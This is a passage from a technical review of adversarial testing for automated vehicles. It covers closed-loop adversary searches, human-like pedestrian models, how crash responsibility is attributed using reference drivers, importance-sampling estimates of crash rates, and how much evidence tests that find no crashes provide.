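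KG-ASG caused far fewer crashes when the tested car could react. The 92.6% figure comes from a car that replayed its recorded drive and could not brake for other road users. Against three controllers that responded to traffic, the first attempt caused a crash in 39.0% to 47.4% of 500 scenarios. The system then used the tested car's response to adjust its attack. For example, if the car had escaped by braking early, the adversary delayed its move. With up to five such attempts, the crash rates rose by 7 to 14 percentage points, to between 51.8% and 55.4%.

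A safety case should therefore use closed-loop tests. The repeated attempts also resemble those of a hostile driver who practises on a fleet of identical cars. A manufacturer should report how the crash rate grows with the number of attempts, since someone who meets the same software every day can try more than five times.

### Pedestrians who behave like people

Adversarial pedestrians in simulators often do things few real people would, such as running at the car to get hit. Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* that tuning a car against such pedestrians makes it too cautious. They used a model called COMMOTIONS, which imitates how people perceive an approaching car, decide whether to cross and start walking. Its settings vary from person to person, and the same simulated person does not always behave the same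 way.

They tested the model at a simulated zebra crossing in CARLA, with one pedestrian and one car approaching at 30 km/h. They first compared it with CARLA's built-in pedestrian, with the car driven by either CARLA's own controller or Autoware, an open-source driving system. In 20 runs for each combination of pedestrian, driving system and starting distance, the human-like pedestrians had no collisions, while the built-in pedestrian, which does not predict the car's motion, had several.

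They then searched for dangerous encounters between CARLA's controller and 100 simulated people. For each person, they ran 60 simulations, using Bayesian optimisation to vary how many seconds away the car was when the encounter began and to look for the shortest post-encroachment time. This is the time between one road user leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. Eight of the 100 people had encounters with a post-encroachment time below 1.5 seconds, the researchers' threshold for a critical event.

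Finally, they used three sets of pedestrians to adjust the distance at which the car starts emergency braking, and tested each result on the 100 human-like pedestrians.

| Pedestrians used for tuning | Shortest post-encroachment time | Runs with sudden braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original car) | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Human-like, most dangerous encounters | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
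| Human-like, chosen at random | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Exaggerated jaywalker | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Searching for dangerous encounters was worthwhile because tuning on random ones left some encounters below 1.5 seconds. The car tuned on the exaggerated jaywalker, who may dash out, freeze in the road or turn back, braked suddenly more often and lost more time.

The comparison is less clear for a hostile pedestrian. COMMOTIONS imitates people who want to cross safely, but someone who wants to stop the car might well freeze or turn back. The car lost about 0.2 seconds more per encounter when tuned against the jaywalker than when tuned against the dangerous human-like cases, a delay a manufacturer might accept. The manufacturer could use the jaywalker to test safety and the human-like model to check that the car remains comfortable and efficient with everyone else.

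### A test vehicle that reacts within the traffic rules

In one American test for driver-assistance systems, which resembles the running example, another car changes lanes in front of the tested car and immediately brakes. Capito, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *A Modeled Approach for Online Adversarial Test of Operational Vehicle Safety*, point out that the other car follows a fixed script, so capable software can game the test. For example, the tested car could move to another lane before the braking starts, so that the other car no longer brakes in front of it.

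Capito and colleagues, at Ohio State University, replace the script with a program that replans the other car's movement ten times a second:

1. It checks whether the other car can get within a chosen "capture" distance of the tested car in the next 2 seconds, whatever the tested car does within assumed limits.
2. If so, the other car follows the movement that achieves this soonest.
3. If not, the program predicts that the tested car will keep its current acceleration and steering for 2 seconds, and moves the other car towards that predicted path.
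4. A controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

The first two steps are a pursuit game like the one in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. If *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the positions of the tested car and the other car, and *T* is the shortest time in which capture is certain, the other car's plan solves

min over *n* of max over *m* of |*p*₀(*T*) − *p*₁(*T*)|²,

where *m* is the tested car's control and *n* the other car's. The program uses a simplified model of both cars, so that it can solve this quickly enough to use while driving.

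Step 3 is necessary because capture is rarely certain from far away. The prediction can be wrong, but the program replaces it a tenth of a second later. The program weights sideways position 100 times as heavily as position along the road, so the other car mainly tries to stay in the tested car's path.

Both planning modes must obey traffic rules, which are expressed as limits on position, speed and acceleration. In the tests with one adversary, it had to stay on a three-lane road and could not cause a crash by rear-ending the tested car. It could brake at no more than 1.7 m/s², below the 2 m/s² that Maierhofer and colleagues treat as abrupt, so it had to create danger through its position and timing.

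Other limits were looser than the law. The adversary could drive at up to 45 m/s (162 km/h), and it could deliberately block another car for a long time, which would probably break the German duty not to obstruct others. A manufacturer using the method would need to set the limits to match the rules of each road.

Both cars started at 18 m/s in the same lane, with the tested car behind the adversary. The tested car used a standard car-following formula with rules for changing lanes. With cautious settings, it got stuck behind the adversary but did not crash. With less cautious settings and a capture distance of 7 m, the adversary switched to pursuit after about 10 seconds, and the cars collided 2.1 seconds later. The cars were 5 m long, so 7 m between their centres leaves 2 m between the bumpers.

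With a capture distance of 12 m, the adversary switched 2 seconds earlier, but the tested car escaped. It accelerated at 2.6 m/s² while changing lanes, above the program's assumed maximum of 0.67 m/s². Capture is certain only if the tested car stays within its assumed limits. Capito and colleagues accept such an escape as safe, even if it is uncomfortable.

The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the program controls the car that moves in 10 m ahead at 20 m/s, and its model limits both cars to braking at 1.7 m/s². If both brake at that limit, the closing speed stays at 5 m/s and the gap shrinks to 2 m in 1.6 seconds, so the program classifies capture as certain. But if the automated car responds in 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s², the gap never falls below about 3.3 m. Assuming stronger brakes would make the prediction more accurate, but the program would find certain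 captures less often.

The method also works with several adversaries, each restricted to its own part of the road so that they do not hit each other. In one simulation, the tested car merged from a ramp and rear-ended one of two cooperating adversaries. When people drove the tested car in the CARLA simulator, the adversary still provoked near-collisions. These were individual demonstrations, so they do not provide a failure rate.

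### Moving to a test track

A track test includes the real sensors, tyres and brakes. Engineers protect the car and its occupants by using soft targets, which are foam or inflatable copies of cars and people. A remotely controlled platform carries the target and is low enough for the tested car to drive over. A program like the one from Ohio State could in principle steer the platform, although Capito and colleagues left track experiments for later. The platform may not be able to brake or swerve like a real car, which would limit the movements the test can cover.

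Safety limits also affect the result. If the target swerves away whenever a crash seems imminent, engineers have to calculate whether the tested car would have hit it. Reducing the speed makes the test much easier, because the stopping distance falls from about 65 m at 25 m/s to about 19 m at half that speed. A failure at low speed is therefore more informative than a pass.

Liu, Guo and colleagues repeated two of their scenarios on a closed road at limited speed, 15 times each. The test vehicle, whose make they kept confidential, reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle in 11 of 15 runs. In 9 of the 15 runs of the other scenario, it did not change course for an accelerating scooter during a left turn. They call the results definitive evidence of physical risk, but with 15 runs the true rate of late reactions to the pedestrian could plausibly be anywhere from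 about 45% to 92%. The results also apply to only one vehicle.

A full search on a track would take too long. The search for dangerous pedestrians ran 60 simulations for each of 100 people, or 6,000 runs in total. At ten minutes per run, including resetting the equipment, the same search would take 1,000 hours on a track. Manufacturers can instead search in simulation and repeat only the worst movements on the track, or use an adversary that adapts during the run.

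Another option is to drive a real car on an empty track while a computer adds simulated road users to its sensor data or to its list of detected objects. Nobody can be hit, so the adversary can drive at full speed. But adding objects to the list bypasses the cameras, so the test would not show how soon the car notices another car moving sideways.

### How a search can mislead

Nie and colleagues describe searches that made another car spin on the spot or take an impossible turn to hit the tested car. Such crashes inflate the failure count and can lead developers to fix problems that do not exist. Rechecking each movement against the stated limits catches most of these crashes, provided the checking program uses a different model of the car from the search.

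In D4+, Bayesian optimisation concentrated on whatever had already worked. In the conditions the researchers examined closely, its successful attacks fell into two or three groups, so its 1,840 crashes may represent only a few weaknesses. Cross-entropy found fewer crashes but explored more widely. Engineers should group crashes by cause, exclude the groups already found, and search again.

A search can also exploit faults in the simulator or the score. In the Ohio State tests, the lanes were 3.7 m wide, so the centres of two cars safely side by side could be 3.7 m apart, well within the 7 m capture distance. CARLA's built-in pedestrians can start only from fixed points, so some began in places other than those Wang, Dogar and colleagues had intended. Repeating a crash in a different simulator helps rule out such faults.

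Finally, the planner tested may be weaker than the real one. At the lowest intensity, ExamPPO's learned planner had no collisions but failed to complete 38% of its trips. CARLA's own controller does not actively yield to pedestrians. ScenGE caused crashes in 82.0% of runs with its three simple planners, but it lowered the driving score of LMDrive, a planner based on a large language model, only from 87.7 to 80.4 out of 100. Results like these show that a search method works, but the manufacturer has to run it on the software it intends to release. After an update, the manufacturer should replay the old crashes and search again, because the new version may have different weaknesses.

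## Deciding which crashes count against the vehicle

The number of crashes found by a search for dangerous movements reveals little about the tested vehicle. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared several search methods on recorded city traffic. An earlier method, STRIVE, and the paper's own method, CARS, produced nearly the same number of crashes, about 410 and 408, but a reference driver would have avoided only 30 of the STRIVE crashes and 362 of the CARS crashes.

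A manufacturer could also point to the unavoidable crashes to dismiss the whole list.

### Replaying the crash with a reference driver

The usual way to separate the crashes is to replay each one:

1. Record the encounter, including every movement the adversary made.
2. Run it again with a reference driver in place of the tested vehicle, while the adversary repeats the same movements.
3. Count the crash against the vehicle only if the reference driver avoids it.

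Suppose a tested car hits a car that cut in 9 m ahead at 20 m/s. The Japanese reference driver needs only 8.8 m to avoid a collision, so the crash counts against the tested car. If the other car had also braked immediately at 6 m/s², the reference driver would have crashed too, and the crash would not count.

Xiao and colleagues state this rule backwards on their project page, as keeping a scenario only if the reference driver still crashes. The formula and results in their paper use the rule given here.

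### How CARS finds and scores crashes

CARS starts from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 city scenes from Boston and Singapore. A classifier chooses which nearby vehicle should be the adversary. It scores each one ten times a second on 13 quantities, such as distance, closing speed and sideways offset. A vehicle takes over as adversary after scoring highest for five steps in a row, which happened partway through 12–16% of runs. On labelled test scenes, the classifier ranked the right vehicle first 83.0% of the time and in the top three 97.8% of the time.

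A diffusion model trained on recorded traffic then proposes the adversary's acceleration and turning for the next 2 seconds. It describes the possible movements with eight overlapping bell curves, so it can keep distinct options, such as braking or drifting across, instead of averaging them. Reinforcement learning adjusts this model to earn a higher reward, which in simplified form is

progress towards the tested car + sideways closeness + sideways closing + crash bonus − time taken.

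Finally, Xiao and colleagues replay each crash with the Fuzzy Safety Model's driver, then with the Japanese model and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The table gives the share of crashes each reference avoided. The crash totals for the first four rows are calculated from the published shares.

| Search method and traffic | Crashes | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
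| STRIVE, city | About 410 | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| Bezier-CAT, city | About 570 | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| SafeSim, city | 29 | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| CARS with one bell curve, city | 62 | 45.2% | 35.5% | 53.2% |
| CARS, city | 408 | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| CARS, Chinese highways | 470 | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| CARS, German roundabout | 927 | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

All three references avoided 73.8% of the CARS city crashes, and all three failed to avoid 2.2%. The comparison with SafeSim is uncertain because SafeSim's share is based on only 29 crashes. It was 13 of 29, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 64%.

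The reward contains no reference driver, although Xiao and colleagues describe the search as optimised for attributable crashes. The replay only sorts the crashes afterwards. The high share of attributable crashes probably comes from how the adversary moves. The reward favours a sustained approach, which gives the tested car time to react, and the eight bell curves keep the movements smooth. With a single bell curve, the share attributable under the Fuzzy Safety Model fell by half.

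### What the 88.7% leaves open

The tested planners were research models, and the main one was a diffusion model similar to the adversary's. Replacing it with a simpler version or with CTG, a model built for simulating traffic, barely changed the share (87.8% and 86.0%). The search therefore transfers between similar research models, but these tests don't show how software on a real taxi would perform.

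Only 26 of the 362 attributable crashes were "hard", which also suggests that the main planner was weak. Xiao and colleagues call a crash hard if the Fuzzy Safety Model's driver has to brake at about 5.8 m/s² or more to avoid it. A better planner would probably have avoided many of the other 336, leaving a shorter list of harder crashes.

CARS does not enforce traffic rules. Its reward has no term for them, and the checks afterwards cover only acceleration (up to 7 m/s²), how abruptly it changes, and sideways acceleration. The adversaries exceeded these limits in 0.04% of time steps, so their movements were physically realistic. But a driver who brakes at 6.9 m/s² for no reason would pass these checks and still break the Vienna Convention. One demonstration on the project page shows an adversary braking sharply in front of the tested car.

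The adversary's strongest acceleration or braking in each run averaged 2.26 m/s². That is mild, but slightly above the 2 m/s² at which braking needs a reason under Maierhofer and colleagues' formula. It is therefore unknown how many of the 362 crashes a lawful adversary could have caused.

An assessor could find out whether the adversary drove lawfully by running a separate rule checker on each recording to look for breaches of the rules on speed, solid lines, priority and unnecessary braking. CARS describes vehicles only by position, speed and direction, so the checker could not detect whether the adversary indicated.

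CARS also uses only one adversary at a time and includes no pedestrians or cyclists, so its results do not cover adversaries working together or someone stepping off a kerb.

### Building responsibility into the search

Some earlier methods reward the search only for crashes that are the tested car's fault. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, used RSS to judge fault. Their search controlled a pedestrian at a crossing and the errors in the car's sensors. Most of the crashes the original version found were not the car's fault. In some, for example, a pedestrian walked into the side of a car that was driving properly. They then counted a crash only if the car had broken the RSS rules for more than a set share of the time. In most of the resulting crashes, the car was responding improperly for over a quarter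 of the run.

This makes the search more efficient, but the search is not aimed at finding crashes in which the car complied with RSS, as could happen after the 10 m cut-in.

*Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2021) presents STARS, which restricts the attackers instead. Several attacking cars share a reward of 10 points if the tested car crashes into anyone, but lose 10.5 points if an attacker changes lanes or accelerates too hard, so one lane change outweighs the reward for a crash. The attackers learned to cooperate without obvious aggression. In one case, one car drove ahead of the tested car and another beside it, and the tested car crashed while trying to overtake between them.

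On a simulated highway with three attackers, the attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time against one planner and 3.7% against another. Liu, Mu and colleagues hold the tested car responsible for every successful attack, but they do not check this with a reference driver. The penalty also discourages all lane changes, including lawful ones, so STARS would tend to miss the cut-in in the running example.

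A simpler method assigns fault by how the vehicles make contact. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) adapts such rules from nuPlan, a benchmark for driving software. The tested car is at fault if it drives into a vehicle ahead, but not if it was stationary or was hit from behind. For most side impacts, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes. These rules are quick to apply but unsuitable for lawful adversaries. Under them, a car is at fault for hitting a driver who cuts in 10 m ahead and brakes at 6 m/s², although both reference drivers in Regulation No. 157 would also have crashed. If an adversary drifts into the side of a car, the car is not at fault, even if it had plenty of time to brake.

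### Where the replay can go wrong

The replayed adversary cannot react. It follows its recorded path even though the reference driver behaves differently from the tested car. This is defensible for the adversary itself, because the question is whether that particular movement was avoidable. A hostile driver who saw the reference driver braking might brake as well, but that would be a different movement, which the search should test separately.

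Fixed paths are a bigger problem for the surrounding traffic. If the reference driver brakes early in the replay, the car behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed. That crash would wrongly excuse the tested vehicle. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes this problem in Waymo's own simulations. In *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), replaying recorded traffic produced many collisions once the automated car left its original path, and models that let the other vehicles react substantially reduced the collisions.

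In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) rewound each simulated crash by 2 seconds, changed the tested car's driving and reran the simulation with the other vehicles free to react. With the more varied of their two sets of simulated drivers, they found 388 crashes at an intersection. Changing the planner's own settings avoided 177, and a separately trained cautious driver avoided another 116. The remaining 95 may still have been avoidable, because they tried only 100 combinations of settings per crash. The test cars also drove at no more than 2 m/s.

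An assessor can combine the two approaches by keeping the adversary's path fixed and letting the other vehicles react.

The replay can start too late. Suppose the tested car is following another car at 25 m/s and has closed the gap to 10 m when that car brakes at 6 m/s². The Japanese reference driver needs a gap of about 25 m to avoid a crash. If the replay starts 2 seconds before the crash, the reference driver starts with the same short gap and also crashes, so the crash isn't counted against the tested car even though it was following too closely. The replay should start before the tested car's first mistake and, for a cut-in, before the other car began to move sideways.

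**CARS can add the tested car's braking to the reference driver's.** The reference driver follows the tested car's recorded path and speed, and the replay subtracts the reference driver's braking from that speed. If the tested car was already braking at 3 m/s² and the Fuzzy Safety Model calls for 6 m/s², the replayed car slows at 9 m/s², 50% more than the model calls for. Some unavoidable crashes may therefore look avoidable. If the tested car was accelerating, the replayed car slows too little, and some avoidable crashes may look unavoidable. Olleja and colleagues avoided this in their replays of real near-crashes by removing the human driver's braking and holding the car's speed constant until the model reacted.

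**The reference drivers only brake.** Xiao and colleagues therefore argue that 88.7% is a lower bound on the share of avoidable crashes, since a driver who could also steer would avoid at least as many. This is correct if the adversary's path is fixed and the replayed braking is physically possible, but the added braking puts the second condition in doubt.

The lack of steering matters most on the roundabout, where the Fuzzy Safety Model classified 394 of 927 crashes as unavoidable. Vehicles there approach at an angle, and slowing down often does not help. The regulation's driver models cover only three motorway situations: a car cutting in, a car ahead braking, and a car leaving the lane to reveal a slower one. Their classification of a roundabout crash as unavoidable is therefore weak evidence that it was.

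Other methods allow for steering. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) counts the safe paths still open to the car and measures how narrow they are and how much effort they take. This shows what the vehicle could have done, but a crash should not count against it if only a racing driver could have followed those paths.

In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) call a crash avoidable if, at any moment in the last 2 seconds, the car had 5 m of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance. On average, about 60% of their crashes were avoidable by this test, but they chose the thresholds themselves. At 25 m/s, the required clear road is about 50 m. If the next lane is occupied, a crash after the 10 m cut-in would therefore count as unavoidable, even when the other car holds its speed and the Japanese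 reference driver avoids the crash.

*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) treats a crash as avoidable only if the car's sensors detected the other vehicle for long enough beforehand. This rule helps find faults in the planner, but in a safety case it would excuse crashes caused by poor sensors.

### When the reference drivers disagree

In 24% of cases in the CARS city results, or about 98 crashes, at least one reference model avoided the crash and at least one did not. Whether these crashes count against the vehicle depends on which model the assessor trusts.

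Olleja and colleagues' replays of 38 near-crashes show errors in two of the models. The simulated driver in the Japanese model reacted in 34 of the events, and in 27 of those it braked later than the real driver, typically by half a second. It crashed in three events, in all of which the other car moved sideways quickly and the model's fixed reaction time left it too little room.

The Fuzzy Safety Model's driver never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, typically by 0.7 seconds. It braked more than 2 seconds earlier in five events, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away. It may therefore avoid crashes that a careful person could not, by braking for small movements that most people would rightly ignore. An assessor using this model is more likely to blame a vehicle wrongly, and less likely to excuse it wrongly, than one using the Japanese model.

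An assessor could handle disagreements with the following rule, after fixing the models and their settings before the search begins:

| Result of the replays | Decision | CARS city crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Every reference driver avoids the crash | Count it | About 301 |
| Some avoid it and some do not | Count it, unless the manufacturer shows that a careful driver would probably have crashed | About 98 |
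| None avoids it | Do not count it yet, and check whether steering or the vehicle's own faster reactions would have worked | About 9 |

Disputed crashes count against the vehicle mainly because wrongly excusing a crash leaves a weakness in the fleet for hostile drivers to exploit, whereas wrongly counting one means the manufacturer has to investigate it. The rule also stops a manufacturer from choosing the most lenient model for each crash. The last row is necessary because Regulation No. 157 requires the system to avoid any collision it safely can, even if a human driver could not.

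The manufacturer needs a fair way to contest whether a crash counts against its vehicle. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, replace the yes-or-no verdict on whether a crash was preventable with a probability. They simulate the same encounter repeatedly with a driver whose reaction time varies between runs, with a mean of 0.92 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.28. They stop once they are 99% sure whether the driver crashes more or less than half the time, which takes at least seven runs.

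Suppose the simulated driver in the running example brakes at 6 m/s² after reacting, and the other car holds 20 m/s. The driver would crash in about 2% of runs with a gap of 10 m, 16% with 8 m and 50% with 6.5 m. The Japanese model and the Fuzzy Safety Model disagree at 8 m, but the simulated driver usually avoids a crash there, so a crash at that gap would count against the vehicle.

The threshold matters as much as the model. If the assessor excused every crash that the simulated driver had in more than 5% of runs, it would excuse the vehicle for all gaps below about 9.3 m instead of 6.5 m. The assessor should therefore also set the threshold in advance, and the manufacturer should report how many crashes it successfully contested.

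## What test results show about the crash rate and the worst case

An assessor cannot calculate how often a vehicle will crash on the road by dividing the crashes that count against it by the number of test runs, because the search was designed to pick dangerous movements. Correcting for this can give the average crash rate in ordinary traffic, but not the risk from someone who deliberately picks the worst movement.

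### Estimating a crash rate from rare events

Importance sampling is a statistical method for measuring rare events. Engineers make dangerous movements much more common in simulation than they are on the road, then weight each result to correct for this. If ordinary traffic produces the movement *a* with probability *P(a)* and the simulation produces it with probability *q(a)*, a crash in that movement has the weight *P(a)*/*q(a)*. Over *n* runs,

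estimated crash rate = (1/*n*) · Σ *P(a)*/*q(a)*, summed over the runs that end in a crash.

Suppose human drivers make a manoeuvre, such as a close cut-in followed by hard braking, in 1 of every 100,000 encounters, and the simulation includes it in 1 of every 10. In 1,000 runs, the manoeuvre occurs about 100 times. If 30 of those runs end in a crash and the 900 runs without the manoeuvre have no crashes, each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001. The estimated crash rate is 30 × 0.0001/1,000, or 3 crashes per million encounters. A simulation of ordinary traffic would need about 10 million encounters to produce 30 crashes.

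With 30 crashes in 100 runs, the true chance of a crash in this manoeuvre is plausibly between 22% and 40%, so the crash rate could be between 2.2 and 4 per million encounters. The estimate also depends on the traffic data. If drivers make the manoeuvre once in 10,000 encounters, the rate is 30 per million.

### Why a hostile driver has no natural frequency

Someone who chooses this manoeuvre on purpose faces the vehicle with a crash chance of 0.3 every time, which is 100,000 times the estimated average. If such drivers account for a share *s* of all encounters, the overall rate is about

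3 per million + 0.3 · *s*.

A share of 1 in 100,000 is enough to double it.

The share *s* is unknown, and it cannot be measured from traffic recordings because it changes as people learn how the vehicle behaves. An assessor can assume a value for *s* and calculate the consequences, but the result only illustrates what would follow if that value were correct.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any movement that causes a failure, most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable one, and failure probability estimation calculates how often failures happen. Only falsification works without a model of how likely each movement is, so it is the only one that suits a lawful adversary.

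A safety case therefore needs separate claims about the crash rate in ordinary traffic and the worst case within the adversary set. In the example, the crash rate is 3 per million and the highest crash probability the search found is 0.3. The true maximum could be higher, because the search may have missed a more dangerous manoeuvre.

### The Michigan tests

Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan designed two tests that an outside body could run without knowing how a vehicle's software works. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test and checks whether the vehicle avoids a collision in known situations. The Driving Intelligence Test uses importance sampling to estimate the vehicle's crash rate over whole journeys.

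For cut-ins, the competency test varies the gap and the speed difference, while the other car holds its speed and does not react. The researchers took the range of both from 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They graded each combination by how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid a crash, compared with how hard human drivers braked in the recordings. The test runs low-, medium- and high-risk cases three times each, and the vehicle fails if it collides in any run.

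This test leaves out two things a hostile driver could use. The other car never brakes after cutting in, so the test covers only the milder version of the running example. The test also excludes cases that need harder braking than any human driver in the recordings used, although a vehicle with quick reactions and good brakes might avoid a crash in some of them.

Liu and colleagues attach a confidence level to a pass by assuming that a vehicle that avoids a crash in one case will probably also avoid one in similar cases. They treat a wide range of cases as similar when the risk is low and a narrow range when it is high:

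radius of the range = 1/risk.

Their cut-in example sets the probability of a hidden failure within that range to zero. The pass is therefore only as reliable as this assumption, and a hostile driver would look for cases where it is false.

The Driving Intelligence Test works as follows:

1. A simulation reproduces ordinary traffic. Simulated drivers sometimes fail to notice one of the six nearest vehicles, and the researchers adjust how often this happens until the mix of crashes resembles real crash statistics.
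2. At each moment, a program scores the possible movements of every vehicle near the tested one. The score is the probability that a human would make the movement, multiplied by the chance that it would cause a crash.
3. The program picks the vehicle with the highest total score and makes its dangerous movements more likely. The others drive normally.
4. The program calculates *P*/*q* for each moment and multiplies these values together to get the weight of the whole run.

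This is a sound way to estimate a crash rate in ordinary traffic, but the dangerous movements it simulates come from human error. A movement that human drivers never make in the traffic model scores zero, so the simulation never includes it, however dangerous it is. The program also estimates danger using a model of a human driver in place of the tested vehicle. It may therefore give a low score to a movement that people handle easily but this vehicle does not, and a hostile driver would look for such movements.

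### What the tests found

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published results for Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source Autoware driving system. It failed 8 of 14 competencies and passed six: responding to cut-ins, following a vehicle, responding to a vehicle drifting into its lane from alongside, stopping for pedestrians at a crossing, passing a vehicle that partly blocks the lane, and obeying traffic lights.

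| Situation | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 78.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle enters the lane | 71.2% |
| Another vehicle turns left | 55.6% |
| Another vehicle merges into a roundabout | 45.9% |
| Autoware turns right | 32.4% |
| Autoware merges into a roundabout | 6.7% |
| Another vehicle turns right | 2.8% |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 2.6% |

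The test includes far more dangerous cases than ordinary traffic does, so these figures are not crash rates on the road. A vehicle that passes may also still be easy to exploit. Autoware had no collisions in the 36 cut-in cases but overreacted in 81% of runs, so a driver who only wanted to slow it down could easily have done so.

In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, compared with about three times per million miles for human drivers in Michigan. Crashes that frequent would soon have appeared even in an ordinary simulation. The result therefore doesn't show how accurate the method would be for a vehicle about as safe as a human driver, which is when importance sampling matters most.

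The laps also exposed weaknesses that an adversary could exploit. When Autoware had priority, it reacted to an aggressive driver only once that driver had entered its path, which led to several crashes. In another case, it stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light because it predicted that a car approaching a red light would not stop. A driver could lawfully cause this by approaching a red light at normal speed and braking late. The crash rate does not include such stops because no crash follows.

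Autoware also got stuck in a small roundabout, but only when a merging car was in a particular position relative to it. This shows that a vehicle can handle one case and still fail in a similar one. The developers have since fixed the fault.

Liu and colleagues also drove a real car with Autoware on a test track among simulated vehicles and saw similar crashes. In one, a simulated car ran a red light, and Autoware braked but still hit it. They gave the software the exact positions of the other vehicles, both on the track and in simulation, so the results don't include errors by its cameras and other sensors. Separately, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all ten cases the researchers tried, five with a vehicle turning left and five with a pedestrian crossing.

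### When a test finds no crashes

Ten passes are weak evidence. If a vehicle crashes with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no crash in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs without a crash | Highest plausible crash chance per run |
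|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 per million |

Even if the Tesla's ten cases had been a random sample, its chance of crashing in such cases could have been as high as 26%. A vehicle would have to drive about a million miles without a crash to show that it crashes no more often than human drivers, who crash three times per million miles.

The same bound applies to the importance-sampling example. Its 900 runs without the dangerous manoeuvre had no crashes, but this shows only that the chance of a crash in an ordinary encounter is below about 0.33%, or 3,300 per million. The estimate of 3 per million therefore assumes that the vehicle never crashes in ordinary encounters. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that automated vehicles can fail during routine driving, so engineers need many more ordinary runs or separate evidence to support that assumption.

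The 3/*n* bound holds only if the engineers draw every run at random from the same set of encounters and do not change the software. It applies to the average chance of a crash over that set, not to the chance in the worst case.

An adaptive search breaks these conditions because it uses earlier results to choose the next run. An algorithm might use 990 of its 1,000 runs to test slight variations of one cut-in, which would reveal almost nothing about merging cars or pedestrians. But a good search is more likely than random sampling to find a crash, so finding none can be stronger evidence. The formula doesn't account for either effect.

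A falsification search that runs out of time without finding a failure gives no guarantee that none exists. *Part-X* (2021) describes this as a major limitation that keeps such methods out of certification. It proposes an algorithm that bounds the probability that failures exist and identifies the regions where they may occur. The demonstrations used standard mathematical test functions and a benchmark based on the F-16 fighter aircraft, so the algorithm would still need testing on driving software.

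A manufacturer can also apply the 3/*n* bound to whole searches. If engineers run the same search 60 times from different random starting points, with 1,000 simulated encounters each time, and no search finds a crash, they can be 95% confident that another search would have less than about a 5% chance of finding one, because the searches are independent. This is useful evidence about a hostile driver who can practise 1,000 times, as long as that driver isn't better than the algorithm at finding weaknesses.

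### What search effort and coverage add

Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to make it fail. *STADS* (2018) compares this to looking for species. If a biologist keeps finding new species, there are probably more to find. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains how to estimate the remaining risk with the Good-Turing estimator, which in its simplest form is

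chance that the next run shows something new ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of runs.

Engineers could classify encounters by the other road user's movement and the vehicle's response. If 10,000 random runs include 20 kinds of encounter that occurred only once, about one in every 500 further runs would show a new kind of encounter, so it would be too early to stop testing. The coverage measure that Zhao and colleagues propose also shows which parts of the adversary set the search has explored too little.

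Adaptive searches distort these estimates too. *STADS* found that the distortion is large early on and shrinks as discoveries slow down. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) note that the probability of finding a particular error rises as the search proceeds, so early runs without a crash can make the remaining risk look too small. They propose estimators that correct for this. The problem was still open in 2026, when Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that this bias prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program a search could ever reach.

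If a manufacturer reports that a search found no failures, it should state the algorithm, the number of runs and restarts, and the coverage. It can measure how well the search works by running it on a version of the software with a known weakness. If the search needs 5,000 runs to find that weakness, 1,000 runs without a failure on the real software are little evidence that it has no similar weakness.

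### Whether retraining removes failures

Developers usually retrain the driving software on the crashes a search finds. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested how to do this well. They argue that training on unavoidable crashes teaches a car nothing useful and makes it too cautious.

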